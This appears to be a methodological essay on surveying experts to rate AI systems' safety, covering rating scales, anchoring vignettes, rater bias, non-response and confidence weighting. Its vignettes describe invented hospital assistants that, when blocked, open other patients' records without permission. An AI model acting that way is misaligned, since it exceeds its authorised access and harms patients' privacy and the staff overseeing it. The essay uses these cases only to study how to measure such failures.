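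Each level represents a rate roughly ten times lower than the one before, from 1 task in 100 down to 1 in 100,000. If the levels were equally spaced, such as one percentage point apart, nearly every system on the market might fall into the same level. Most experts would not know enough to use finer steps, since few could tell a rate of 1 in 3,000 from 1 in 5,000.

The definition draws on two behaviours that Anthropic scores in its own audits: ignoring explicit constraints, and "reckless tool-use", which means going beyond a request in ways that could be hard to reverse. The hospital's version leaves out reversibility because the seriousness of an action should be rated in a separate question.

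V-Dem's question on political killings uses one scale to rate both how widespread the killings are and whether leaders support them. According to *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026), the lowest level describes systematic killings that top leaders typically incite or approve, and the second-highest describes a few isolated killings that leaders neither incite nor approve. An expert on a country whose leaders ordered two killings that year will find no level that fits.

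Scales that cover several kinds of harm are harder still to write. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the top level of severity includes both more than a million deaths and a lasting authoritarian takeover, though the researchers concede that such a takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. As they describe the scale, "severe" financial losses end at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones start above $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level. They also warn that small changes to the levels could move some risks across the 10% threshold they use to report catastrophic outcomes. One risk, harm to AI systems, fitted none of the scale's ten areas of harm. The researchers told experts to adapt the human rights column for this risk, and several experts replied that their ratings reflected confusion about the question.

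The hospital's question also needs a separate "don't know" option, so that experts with no basis for an answer don't choose the middle level.

### Anchoring vignettes

Careful wording cannot make everyone use a scale the same way, especially when there is no rate to ask for, as in a question about how willing managers are to delay a release. King and colleagues cite an example from the economist Amartya Sen. People in Kerala, the Indian state with the highest literacy and longevity, report the most illness, while people in Bihar, where medical care is poor, report very little. Similarly, experts who have spent years breaking AI systems may rate every system lower because they know what a good one could do.

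An anchoring vignette is a short description of an invented case that every rater scores on the same scale as the real ones. Everyone reads the same text, so differences in the scores reveal differences in how people use the scale. Suppose one expert gives System X a 3, a good invented system a 4 and a poor one a 2, while another gives them 2, 3 and 1. Their scores for System X differ, but both place it between the invented systems, so the second expert is probably just more severe. (Statistical models can make this correction for a whole panel, as a later section explains.)

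King and colleagues usually write five to seven vignettes per question. Their set on political influence describes five people who all lack clean drinking water. Alison supports an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and seems likely to win, while Moses cannot vote and believes that nobody in government cares. The vignettes keep the problem the same and vary only how much say each person has. V-Dem's vignettes mention no country or year, and Pemstein and colleagues explain that the project writes each one to fall near the boundary between two levels, where it reveals most about where an expert draws the line. Two vignettes for the hospital's question could read:

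> **System A:** A ward assistant can read patient records and draft messages, and nurses give it about 100 tasks a day. When it cannot open a record it needs, it nearly always stops and tells the nurse. A full audit of its first year found a handful of cases in which it filled the gap by opening another patient's record without permission. **System B:** A ward assistant can read patient records and draft messages, and nurses give it about 100 tasks a day. When it cannot open a record it needs, it often looks for another way before telling the nurse. A full audit of its first year found that it opened another patient's record without permission a few times in a typical month.

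System A falls near the boundary between "occasionally" and "rarely", and System B near the boundary between "often" and "occasionally". The phrases "a handful" and "a few times" are deliberately loose, because with exact counts every expert would do the same division and their answers wouldn't show how they use the scale. But readers may also interpret these phrases differently, so the hospital would have to pilot them.

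V-Dem had too many questions to pilot all its vignettes. After each update, it checks whether experts rank the vignettes consistently, and in 2018 it replaced about 20% of the worst-performing vignettes. Experts may skip the vignettes, but nearly 80% of those who return for an update have often answered them.

The method depends on two assumptions. Vignette equivalence means all raters understand a vignette in the same way, apart from random error. It fails if a security specialist reads System A's actions as break-ins and a nurse reads them as harmless shortcuts. Response consistency means each rater applies the same standard to invented and real cases. It fails if an expert forgives an unnamed assistant for something she would hold against a real one made by a company she distrusts.

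Both assumptions can fail in practice. Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and O'Donnell (2011), in *Slipping Anchor?*, tested them on older people in England who had rated their own physical and mental functioning. They tested equivalence by looking for systematic differences in how far apart people placed two vignettes. They tested consistency by using objective health measures to work out how people applied the scale to themselves. The data contradicted both assumptions, although a weaker test did not reject consistency for mental functioning. Experts who rate products may meet the assumptions better, since they have less pride at stake than people rating their own memory. Repeating the consistency test for AI systems would require good objective measures of the behaviour being rated, which are missing for many of the questions that call for experts.

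Results from political experts are more encouraging. *Anchoring the Experts* found that specialists across Europe were very consistent in how they ordered three invented political parties from left to right. *A Global Scale of Economic Left-Right Party Positions* (de la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 48 countries. Of 735 experts, 53 skipped the vignettes and only eight put the parties in the wrong order. American experts placed the centrist party further left than others did, and Danish experts placed the right-wing party further right. Correcting for these differences moved some real parties noticeably but had little effect overall, as the raw and corrected positions had a correlation of 0.992.

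That result may not carry over to AI safety. Political scientists have used the left–right scale for decades, and de la Cerda and colleagues expected it to work well across different settings because it is fairly simple. AI experts have no comparable shared scale. Ranking systems correctly is also only a minimum requirement, because two raters can agree that System A is better than System B and still disagree about how much better.

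King and colleagues recommend asking about the real case first and then showing the vignettes in random order. But vignettes have to come first if they are meant to teach people how to use the scale, which was one of their purposes in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025). That survey had some participants rate the invented lives before choosing between them, and others afterwards. The hospital could likewise show the vignettes first to half its experts and check whether this changes their ratings of real systems.

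### Common errors in answering

A halo effect occurs when a general impression of a company influences its scores on each question. In the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic came first or joint first in all six domains. It may be the most careful company in every respect, or a good reputation may have raised some of its grades. Organisers can reduce the problem by having experts rate all the systems on one question before moving to the next, so that they compare the systems on that question alone.

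Experts may also rely on reputation when they lack evidence, or let their own views determine their answers. De la Cerda and colleagues cite an analysis of an earlier survey of party positions in which almost 16% of the experts showed ideological bias. AI experts have loyalties too, and some have worked for the companies they would rate. Requiring raters to name the main fact behind each score won't remove bias, but it lets others see which scores are based on little more than a company's reputation.

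Some raters avoid the ends of a scale, while others use almost nothing but the ends. Vignettes describing invented systems can help with this if they cover the whole range. If a rater gives the best and worst invented systems the same middling score, the organiser can learn very little from that rater's scores for real systems.

The order of the questions can affect ratings, since experts may judge later systems against the first. Randomizing the order for each expert spreads this effect evenly across systems. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes some checks on people who judge AI answers for training, and these would also suit expert surveys. Showing a rater the same pair of answers in opposite orders can expose careless judging. Repeating a question later can reveal that the rater had no settled opinion, and rewording it shows whether the opinion depends on the phrasing.

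Long surveys tire people. Nine companies and 37 indicators, as in the AI Safety Index, make 333 combinations, which would take more than five hours to rate at a minute each. Forcing people to slow down can add to the problem. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) tried requiring at least five seconds on each vignette, but dropped the rule because it made the survey notably longer and less popular, and recorded the time people took instead. In its pilots, most participants needed 16 to 24 minutes, rather than the expected 10 to 15.

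Shortcuts can also make a survey look more precise than it is. V-Dem's software lets experts drag one score across many years, so Pemstein and colleagues treat any period in which no expert changes a score as a single observation. Counting the same judgement many times would exaggerate the experts' reliability. The same problem arises when an expert gives five successive versions of a chatbot the same score without thinking about each one.

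### An experiment with hidden names

An organiser can test for a halo effect by hiding the companies' names from half the raters. Each expert receives the same file of evidence on six companies and answers the same five questions about each. A random half see the real names, while the others see "Company A" to "Company F".

If names have no influence, experts who see the company names and experts who don't should give similar scores. A reputation effect would lead those who see the names to give admired companies higher scores on average, or unpopular companies lower ones. A halo effect should also make their scores on different questions more strongly correlated than the other group's. Some correlation will remain even without names, because a company that is careful about one thing is often careful about others.

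An expert who sees a company's name may remember something true that is missing from the file, so a difference in scores between experts who see the name and those who don't could come from knowledge as well as prejudice. The survey should therefore include a question for which the file contains all the relevant information, such as how precisely a company's published policy specifies when it would halt a release, with the full policy attached. If seeing the name still changes the scores, the most likely explanation is the experts' general impression of the company.

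The experiment needs far more people than a typical panel has, and the Summer 2026 index's panel of seven would have been too small for it. If experts' scores for a company typically vary by about one level, then by a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 64 people for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of half a level.

Hiding names often fails because the evidence identifies the company. Nearly all AI experts would recognise the maker of a chatbot that reportedly produced sexual images of minors, or a company that sells one model under two names with different filters. The amount of evidence is also a clue, since some companies publish hundreds of pages and others almost nothing. Removing every clue could remove the most important evidence. Hiding names works best for short extracts, such as a paragraph from a safety policy, and worst for questions about a company's legal structure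 or past conduct.

Organisers should ask the raters at the end which companies they recognised. They shouldn't simply discard everyone who guessed correctly, because those people are probably the best informed. If most raters recognised most of the companies, similar scores in the two groups would be weak evidence of whether names matter.

### Memory or a shared file

V-Dem's experts work independently and draw on different sources, some better than others, whereas the AI Safety Index gives all its panellists the same file of evidence. If two panellists disagree, the organiser knows that they interpreted the evidence differently rather than having read different sources. The shared file also helps experts with narrow experience to rate companies they barely know.

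However, everyone who relies on the file shares its gaps. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 warns that most sessions in its automated audit of the model's behaviour were in English, so the audit gives too little weight to problems that arise more easily in other languages. A hospital with many Spanish-speaking patients would learn little about the risks to those patients from 25 experts who had all relied on that audit.

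A file could reduce disagreement among experts and still make their average less accurate. Suppose, using invented figures, that experts who answer from memory have the same errors as in the earlier example (10 points individual, 5 shared), and that a file cuts the individual errors to 5 but raises the shared error to 7. A single expert's typical error then falls from about 11 points to 8.6. But the typical error of the average of 25 experts rises from 5.4 points to about 7.1, even though the experts agree more closely. It is uncertain whether real files have this effect, since experts who answer from memory may all have read the same news.

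An organiser can get some of the benefits of both methods by having experts rate each system twice. Experts first rate the systems from memory and submit any evidence they can share. The organiser checks that evidence and adds it to the file, and the experts then rate the systems again with the file in front of them. Large changes between the two ratings show where the file mattered. Some experts will stick to their first rating out of pride, so a few should see the file before they give any rating. Experts still can't add confidential information to the file, but they can let it affect their ratings.

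## Choosing the experts and correcting for those who do not answer

A well-written question still gives a poor rating if the wrong people answer it. A survey's organiser has to decide whose judgement the survey should represent, find those people, and estimate how answers from those who did not reply would have changed the result.

### Defining the population

The population of a survey is everyone whose judgement it is meant to represent. The organiser should define the population before collecting names, because otherwise it will be whoever is on the address list.

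"AI experts" is too vague a definition of who to survey, and two recent surveys used different criteria. *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a University College London survey (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), sampled people who had posted a paper in one of four AI categories on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. That includes social scientists who study AI and scientists in other fields who only use it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* admitted only people with at least two years in a relevant role, such as a job at an AI lab or a government AI agency, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. A specialist in image recognition who has never read a safety evaluation would qualify for the first survey but probably not the second.

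Knowing how to build AI systems doesn't guarantee knowledge of safety research. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Of these, 58% knew at most the name of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. (Whether such familiarity makes a rating more accurate is a matter for the next section.)

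The hospital might define the survey population as people who, in the past six months, have tested, installed or investigated faults in at least two of the nursing assistants on the market. There may be only a few hundred such people, and nobody keeps a list. The hospital would have to build one from several sources and say whom it probably missed.

Any list used to recruit experts will leave some out. O'Donovan and colleagues chose arXiv partly because researchers in companies and the public sector also use it, but 77% of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The AI Impacts survey recruits authors from leading AI conferences. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

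### What each group can see

Five groups of people might plausibly rate an AI system's safety, and each has different evidence and different reasons to lean one way.

| Group | What its members can see | What may bias them |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Unpublished tests and incidents; whether managers follow the safety policy | Salary, shares, loyalty or a grievance; confidentiality agreements limit what they can say |
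| Outside evaluators | How systems from several companies fail under similar attacks | Companies may pay them or control their access; they see more failures than ordinary use |
| Academics | Whether a test measures what its designers claim | Research grants, attachment to their own methods, reliance on published results |
| Policy specialists | Companies' commitments, legal duties and dealings with regulators | Their employer's political aims; reliance on documents |
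| Security practitioners | Real attacks, and how customers set up the products they buy | Some sell protection; they may judge every system by what a determined attacker could do |

Which group to survey depends on the question. Security practitioners and outside evaluators are well placed to estimate how often an assistant exceeds its authorised task. For questions about dangerous medical advice, the hospital needs clinicians, who appear in none of the five groups.

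When the groups disagree, the average depends on how many people the organiser takes from each. Field asked respondents how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The mean was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. A panel with one safety researcher for every nine academics would average 3.10, slightly on the side of agreement, while a panel split evenly between the two would average 2.42, clearly on the side of disagreement. An organiser should therefore set the proportions of each group in advance and publish each group's mean beside the overall one.

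### Recording and testing conflicts of interest

Organisers should record each rater's current and recent employers, funding, shareholdings and public positions on AI before the rating begins. People with conflicts of interest are often the best informed, so organisers should usually keep them and test whether their ties affect the results.

The way a survey chooses its raters can create conflicts of interest. In *AI Reliability & Security Research Priorities*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked experts to rate areas of technical research, including whether an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant progress. They recruited mainly people who had written key publications in each area and encouraged them to rate only areas they knew. The raters were therefore informed, but many would presumably have benefited from the money. Because the answers were anonymous, the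 researchers could not check whether people favoured their own fields.

A survey's funder can also have an interest in the results. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* and reviewed its design, but according to the paper it did not influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists risk practitioners from financial services among the experts, and the panel named finance as one of the three sectors most vulnerable to AI risks. That may be correct, and a simple check would be whether experts who don't work in finance gave the same answer.

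In GovAI's 2023 survey, employees of AI companies agreed with the 50 proposals more strongly than people from civil society or academia did, even though the proposals would restrict their employers. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average agreement was 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. However, GovAI had selected people for their knowledge of safety and governance, so these employees may not have been typical of their companies.

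The type of employer also matters for some questions and not others. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what worried them most about AI. Researchers in companies were more likely than those in universities to name hype (7% against 4%) and less likely to name environmental damage (almost none against about 2%). Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about the same share of both groups named existential risk. An organiser who compared the groups only on existential risk would wrongly conclude that the type of employer made no difference.

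For ratings of named companies, the most useful test is whether people favour their own employer. Suppose Company A's staff rate their employer 3.5 and Company B 2.0, while everyone else rates the two companies 2.5 and 2.0. Company A's staff rate their own employer a point higher than others do, but they agree with others about Company B, so they aren't lenient in general. As with the ratings of Tencent, the organiser can't tell from the scores alone whether the reason is loyalty or better knowledge, but can publish the ranking with and without people's ratings of their own employers. If the order is the same in both, the reason doesn't affect the ranking.

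### How AI surveys have recruited their experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers in between. The researchers recruited participants through a database of experts, nominations by colleagues, a public self-nomination form, and professional networks. They could count invitations only for the first two channels, where 163 of the 826 people invited completed the survey. The other 109 of the 272 participants came through the form and professional networks, and nobody knows how many people saw those invitations and ignored them. The researchers warn that people who nominate themselves may be more worried about AI than experts in general.

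Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Most of the safety researchers among them came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. The averages published for the safety researchers could all come from a group of only seven people, so the large gap between safety researchers and academics partly reflects the views of a few colleagues.

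O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, and 53 responded. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) chose 303 specialists in fields ranging from AI safety to biological weapons and asked them which safety measures would work; 76 responded. The University College London team emailed 99,516 authors chosen at random from a list of 165,226 and offered no payment.

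Invitations to another survey, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), said only that it concerned AI, so that the specific topic would not affect who chose to take part. This is a sensible precaution, but people can still quit once they open the survey and see the topic. Of the 582 researchers who answered the first question, 502 finished.

| Survey | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
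| GovAI (2023) | 92 | 51 | 55% |
| Uuk and colleagues (2024) | 303 | 76 | 25% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), traceable invitations only | 826 | 163 | 20% |
| O'Brien and colleagues (2025) | 515 | 53 | 10% |
| Field (2025) | 1,090 | 111 | 10% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues (2026) | 99,516 | 7,595 started, 5,318 finished | 7.6% or 5.3% |
| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) | – | 582 | 6.2% |

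These rates are not strictly comparable. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but they analysed only 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the people they had invited. GovAI's 55% is now mainly of historical interest, since no later survey in the table comes close. That rate was high partly because GovAI invited a short list of experts, chosen with their availability and willingness to take part in mind.

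### How non-response biases a result

A survey goes wrong if the people who answer differ from those who don't. The size of the error is:

bias = (1 − response rate) × (mean of respondents − mean of non-respondents)

Suppose the hospital uses its scale from 0 to 4, on which higher scores mean a safer system. Of the experts surveyed, 20% respond, and their mean score is 2.0. If the other 80% would have averaged 3.0, the mean for the whole population would be 2.8, so the bias is 0.8 × (2.0 − 3.0) = −0.8.

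The formula also shows why a response rate alone is a poor guide to accuracy. With the same one-point gap, the bias would be about 0.92 at the 7.6% response rate of the University College London survey and 0.45 at GovAI's 55%. If there were no gap, the bias would be zero at any response rate. Halving the gap would reduce the bias more than raising the response rate from 7.6% to 20%.

The organiser doesn't know how the non-respondents would have answered on average. Mitchell ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people and those who are keen to be heard. Uuk and colleagues have some evidence that junior people are more likely to respond. Junior experts made up 12% of the people they approached and 18% of those who answered, while the senior share fell from 33% to 25%.

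Researchers can also test how strong a selection effect would have to be to change a conclusion. Roughly 40% of AI Impacts respondents saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. If people with that view were 1.5 times as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share would be about 31%. If they were twice as likely, it would be 25%. Even with a strong selection effect, a substantial minority would hold this view, but a claim that depended on the exact figure of 40% would be wrong.

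Rankings of systems are often more reliable than their absolute scores, because missing answers that shift every score by the same amount leave the order unchanged. The order can change when experts' reasons for not answering relate to one company. For example, a company with unusually strict confidentiality agreements may lose its best-informed raters while its competitors keep theirs.

### Four remedies and their limits

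**Comparing early with late answers.** People who answer only after two reminders came close to not answering, so they may resemble those who never did. If the average score is 1.8 among experts who answer the first email, 2.1 among those who answer after one reminder and 2.4 among those who answer after two, the experts who never answered would probably have given still higher scores. This check takes little extra work, because most surveys send reminders anyway. But someone who answers late may just have been on holiday, and someone like Mitchell will not answer a stranger's email however many reminders follow.

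**Weighting by known traits.** People from industry made up 17.2% of the experts whom Uuk and colleagues approached but only 7.9% of those who answered. About six of 52 industry experts replied (12%), compared with 27% in academia and 29% in non-profits. An analyst could restore the balance by counting each industry answer about 2.2 times, but the weighted answers would represent industry only if the six who replied think like the 46 who didn't. If only the most worried people in industry took part, weighting would more than double the influence of their answers. Adjusting for seniority as well would increase this risk, because one or two respondents might then represent all senior people in industry.

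The organiser can follow up a random subset of non-respondents, making a serious effort to reach them by telephone and offering a proper fee. Suppose the hospital invited 1,000 experts and 200 answered, with a mean of 2.0. It draws 60 of the remaining 800 at random, persuades 45 of them to answer, and finds that they average 3.0. The estimate for the whole population is then 0.2 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 3.0 = 2.8. The money is much better spent this way than on a small payment to everyone, because it buys information about the people the survey missed. The 15 who still refuse can bias the estimate, and a fee or telephone call may change what people say.

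**Calculating bounds.** Bounds are the lowest and highest values the population mean could have, whatever the non-respondents think. In the hospital's original survey, the mean would be 0.4 if all 800 non-respondents would have answered 0, and 3.6 if they would all have answered 4. This range covers most of the scale, so we can conclude very little from the survey alone. After the follow-up, only the 15 refusals are unknown, and the range shrinks to between 2.2 and 3.0. Chance adds about 0.2 in each direction if ratings typically vary by one level, because 60 people cannot represent 800 exactly. The great advantage of bounds over the other methods is that they assume nothing about why people stayed silent, but at the response rates usual in AI surveys, they are too wide to be of much use without a follow-up.

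### Experts who skip some systems

Experts who do answer the survey often leave some questions blank. That is usually honest, but it means that different experts rate different systems.

O'Brien and colleagues asked about 105 research areas and received 546 assessments, or about five per area. The most popular area had 16 raters, while 29 areas had so few that the researchers dropped them from the ranking. The top-ranked area scored a perfect 5 for importance, but only three people rated its importance and four rated its prospects for progress. Coverage was uneven even though the researchers had contacted roughly equal numbers of specialists for each category and sent 45 extra invitations where answers were scarce. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

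Ratings of AI systems would probably follow the same pattern. Nearly every expert has used the most famous chatbots, so a broad mix of experts would rate them. A little-known AI assistant for hospitals might get a dozen raters, most of whom had helped to build it, bought it or hacked it. Its average rating would then reflect the unusual makeup of that group as well as the safety of the product.

The Delphi study suggests that results may depend on which experts are asked. Experts rated the severity only of risks in their own field, but all of them could choose their three main worries from the full list. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the whole panel's worries but 20th in severity among the experts who rated it. The comparison is imperfect because the two questions differ. Still, the researchers suggest that experts may give more weight to prominent risks outside their own field,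 and also warn that specialists may be especially concerned about the risks they study.

The best safeguard is to compare two systems only through people who rated both. Suppose 90 experts give a famous system an average of 2.5, while 12 give an obscure one 2.0. The obscure system looks worse by half a point. But if the same 12 people gave the famous system only 1.7, they are harsh raters who prefer the obscure system by 0.3. Twelve people are too few to show which system is better, but the half-point gap was misleading because it compared different groups of raters.

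Organisers can also assign systems to experts at random, as Zhang and colleagues did with companies in their 2019 survey. This stops experts from choosing only the systems they feel strongly about, but they may be assigned systems they don't know well. Organisers should therefore ask anyone who answers "don't know" whether they have never used the system, have used it too little to judge, or are not free to comment. The last answer is particularly informative because the people who give it probably know a lot. Published ratings should always include the number of people who rated each system.

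### How many experts are enough

Because averaging leaves shared errors in place, the number of raters matters less than how far their errors are independent. The effective number of raters is the number of fully independent experts who would give an equally precise average:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of raters and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The formula assumes that all raters make errors of similar size and that the errors of every pair of raters are equally correlated.

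The latest AI Safety Index panel had seven raters. If the correlation between any two raters' errors were 0.5, the panel would be as informative as 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.5) = 1.75 independent experts. The actual correlation is unknown, but the example shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a group.

| Raters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 3.2 | 1.75 |
| 25 | 25 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
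| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

The effective number of raters never exceeds 1/ρ, however many raters there are. This limit is five when ρ is 0.2 and two when it is 0.5. The middle column matches the earlier example, which had individual errors of 10 points and a shared error of 5. Going from 25 raters to 100 helped so little there because 25 raters were already equivalent to 4.3 independent experts, close to the limit of five.

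Few people outside the companies can run large tests, so many experts depend on the same system cards, public benchmarks and news reports. An error in one of these sources affects everyone who relies on it, which raises ρ.

Shared professional circles have a similar effect. Colleagues recommend the same articles to one another, hear the same rumours at conferences and learn which opinions their field respects. Asking experts to nominate colleagues, a common recruitment method, makes this worse because they tend to nominate people they know and agree with. Separate surveys can also share participants. GovAI lists Russell and Trager, who sat on the index's Summer 2026 panel, and Newman, who sat on the previous panel, as participants in its 2023 survey. Any agreement between the two projects therefore partly reflects the views of the same people.

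Adding a different kind of expert can help more than adding many similar ones. Eight academics whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent raters. Four academics and four security practitioners would be equivalent to 3.2 if errors were correlated at 0.5 within each group but unrelated between the groups. In practice, the two groups will have read some of the same material, so errors may also be correlated between groups. If that correlation is 0.2, the mixed panel is equivalent to 2.4 independent raters, which is still more than eight or even a hundred academics would provide.

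The organiser cannot estimate ρ from the ratings alone. Experts may agree because they share an error or because they are all correct, and the organiser needs some questions with known answers to tell which. Until the organiser has tested raters on such questions, it is safer to report the result for several plausible values of ρ than to treat 25 experts' ratings as independent.

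## How much weight an expert's stated confidence deserves

Survey organizers can ask experts how sure they are of their ratings and give more weight to the surest experts' answers. This improves the result only if the surest experts are also right more often.

### Asking about doubt

An expert who gives System X a 2 and says she is only half sure may have any of several reasons. She may be short of facts, because she has watched the assistant for a week rather than a year. She may not know what the question means, for instance whether opening the wrong record counts if the nurse typed the wrong name. Or she may never have used the system and be guessing. More evidence would help an expert who is short of facts, but someone puzzled by the wording needs a clearer question, and someone who has never used the system shouldn't give a score at all. The hospital can ask about each kind of doubt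 separately:

In the survey, experts first say whether they have seen enough of System X to judge how often it acts outside its task. Those who haven't choose "don't know" and skip the other questions. The rest say whether any part of the question was unclear and, if so, how they read it and what score they would give on another reading. They then rate how likely it is that the level they chose is correct, from 0 (certainly wrong) to 100 (certainly right). Finally, they estimate how many times System X would act outside its task in the next 10,000 tasks, giving a low and a high number that they are 90% sure the true number lies between.

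A low confidence figure can't replace a "don't know" answer. Someone guessing at random among five levels would be right about one time in five, and so would honestly report a confidence of 20. If answers are weighted by confidence, ten such guessers would together carry more weight (10 × 20 = 200) than two experts who know the system well and report 90 each (2 × 90 = 180).

Percentages can also mean different things to different people. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) separates a probability stated inside a claim from confidence in the claim. Its example is a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and has been right about such predictions 19 times out of 20. This 95% describes the forecaster's record, not tomorrow's weather. Similarly, an expert might put the chance of a serious data leak this year at 1% and have very little confidence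 in that estimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies predictions, agreed to correct a misunderstanding of this kind in the report on its regular survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the survey, had objected to a reported 28% chance of slow AI progress. Respondents had considered which of several scenarios would best match reality, and a scenario can be the best match on offer without coming true as written.

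A range is useful because events can prove it wrong. The hospital can compare a range with its own logs, but nobody can show that a confidence of 70 was too high for a rating without knowing the correct rating. Experts in LEAP also give ranges. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert saw a 25% chance that leading AI companies would be worth $13 million or less per employee in 2026, a 25% chance of $21 million or more, and so a 50% chance of a figure in between.

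### What confidence weights do to an average

Three experts give System X scores of 2, 2 and 4, with confidence of 30, 30 and 90. The plain mean is 2.67. Weighting each score by its confidence gives:

(2 × 30 + 2 × 30 + 4 × 90) / (30 + 30 + 90) = 3.2

The difference is about half a level, or about a threefold change in the failure rate, because each level on the hospital's scale represents a roughly tenfold change. The weighted mean is probably closer to the truth if the third expert has spent months testing System X, but the weights have made the rating worse if he is simply sure of everything.

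People also differ in how they use confidence scales, as they do with rating scales. *What makes experts reliable?* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2019), a study of V-Dem's democracy experts, found that many reported full confidence in every rating they gave. The researchers also warn that average confidence may differ for reasons unrelated to knowledge, and name gender as perhaps the most likely reason. If men on a panel report higher confidence than equally knowledgeable women, weighting ratings by confidence gives the men more influence.

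V-Dem uses its experts' stated confidence cautiously. Experts give each rating a confidence score from 0 to 100, but Pemstein and colleagues use these scores only to calculate a starting estimate for each country, which their statistical model then adjusts. In earlier versions of the dataset, the project also treated a change in an expert's confidence as a sign that a new period had begun, but it dropped this rule because it made the estimates jumpy without any clear benefit.

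### Whether confident experts do better

The best evidence for confidence weights comes from the same study of democracy experts. Marquardt and colleagues randomly chose six of V-Dem's 121 expert-rated questions, on subjects such as the harassment of journalists. They estimated each expert's reliability from how closely the expert's ratings followed those of others who had rated the same cases, after adjusting for differences in how experts used the rating scale. They then looked for traits associated with high reliability.

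Experts with higher average confidence were more reliable on five of the six questions. The difference remained on four when the researchers held other traits constant and allowed for all the uncertainty in their estimates. They present the size of the effect in charts rather than as a single figure, but describe confidence as one of the few traits with a fairly strong relationship to reliability. Age, gender and type of employer made little difference. The most consistent sign of a reliable expert was varying scores from case to case.

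Reliability here means agreement with other experts, which Marquardt and colleagues point out is not necessarily accuracy. A confident expert who shares a common mistake will therefore look reliable. They also averaged each expert's confidence across her ratings, so the study cannot show whether she does better on the ratings she feels surest of.

Research that compares confidence with known answers is much less encouraging. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) analysed over 13,300 stock market forecasts by American financial executives. The executives gave ranges that should have contained the actual return 80% of the time, but only 36% of the ranges did. Many executives were predicting the same few dozen returns, so the forecasts are not 13,300 independent tests, but the gap is still very large.

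Expertise doesn't necessarily reduce overconfidence. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, asked computing professionals and students for 90% ranges about both the computing industry and the students' university. Each group's ranges were closer to the truth on the subject it knew, but they were also narrower. The two effects cancelled out, so people were about equally overconfident on both subjects. A hospital would benefit from asking such experts for a best guess, but it should not assume that their 90% ranges contain the right answer 90% of the time.

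Overconfidence is especially harmful when a conclusion depends on several judgements. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of an argument that an AI system could not help hackers much. The fragment had seven parts, all of which had to hold, and they calculated that 95% confidence in the fragment would require 99.3% confidence in each part. If experts who claimed 99.3% confidence were right only 90% of the time, and their errors were unrelated, the chance that all seven parts held would be 48%.

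### The forecasting record of AI experts

Some of AI experts' judgements can be checked against what later happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on 169 people who made predictions in 2022. Some were specialists in AI or other risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By the time of the report, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

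Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. On four questions about it, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters had given them 9.7%. The biggest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Specialists had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

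Four surprises about AI are weaker evidence than they seem, because they probably had much the same cause. Superforecasters had given the four outcomes probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. These imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen if the questions were unrelated, but as much as 2.3% if one burst of progress would produce them all. The same forecasters were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

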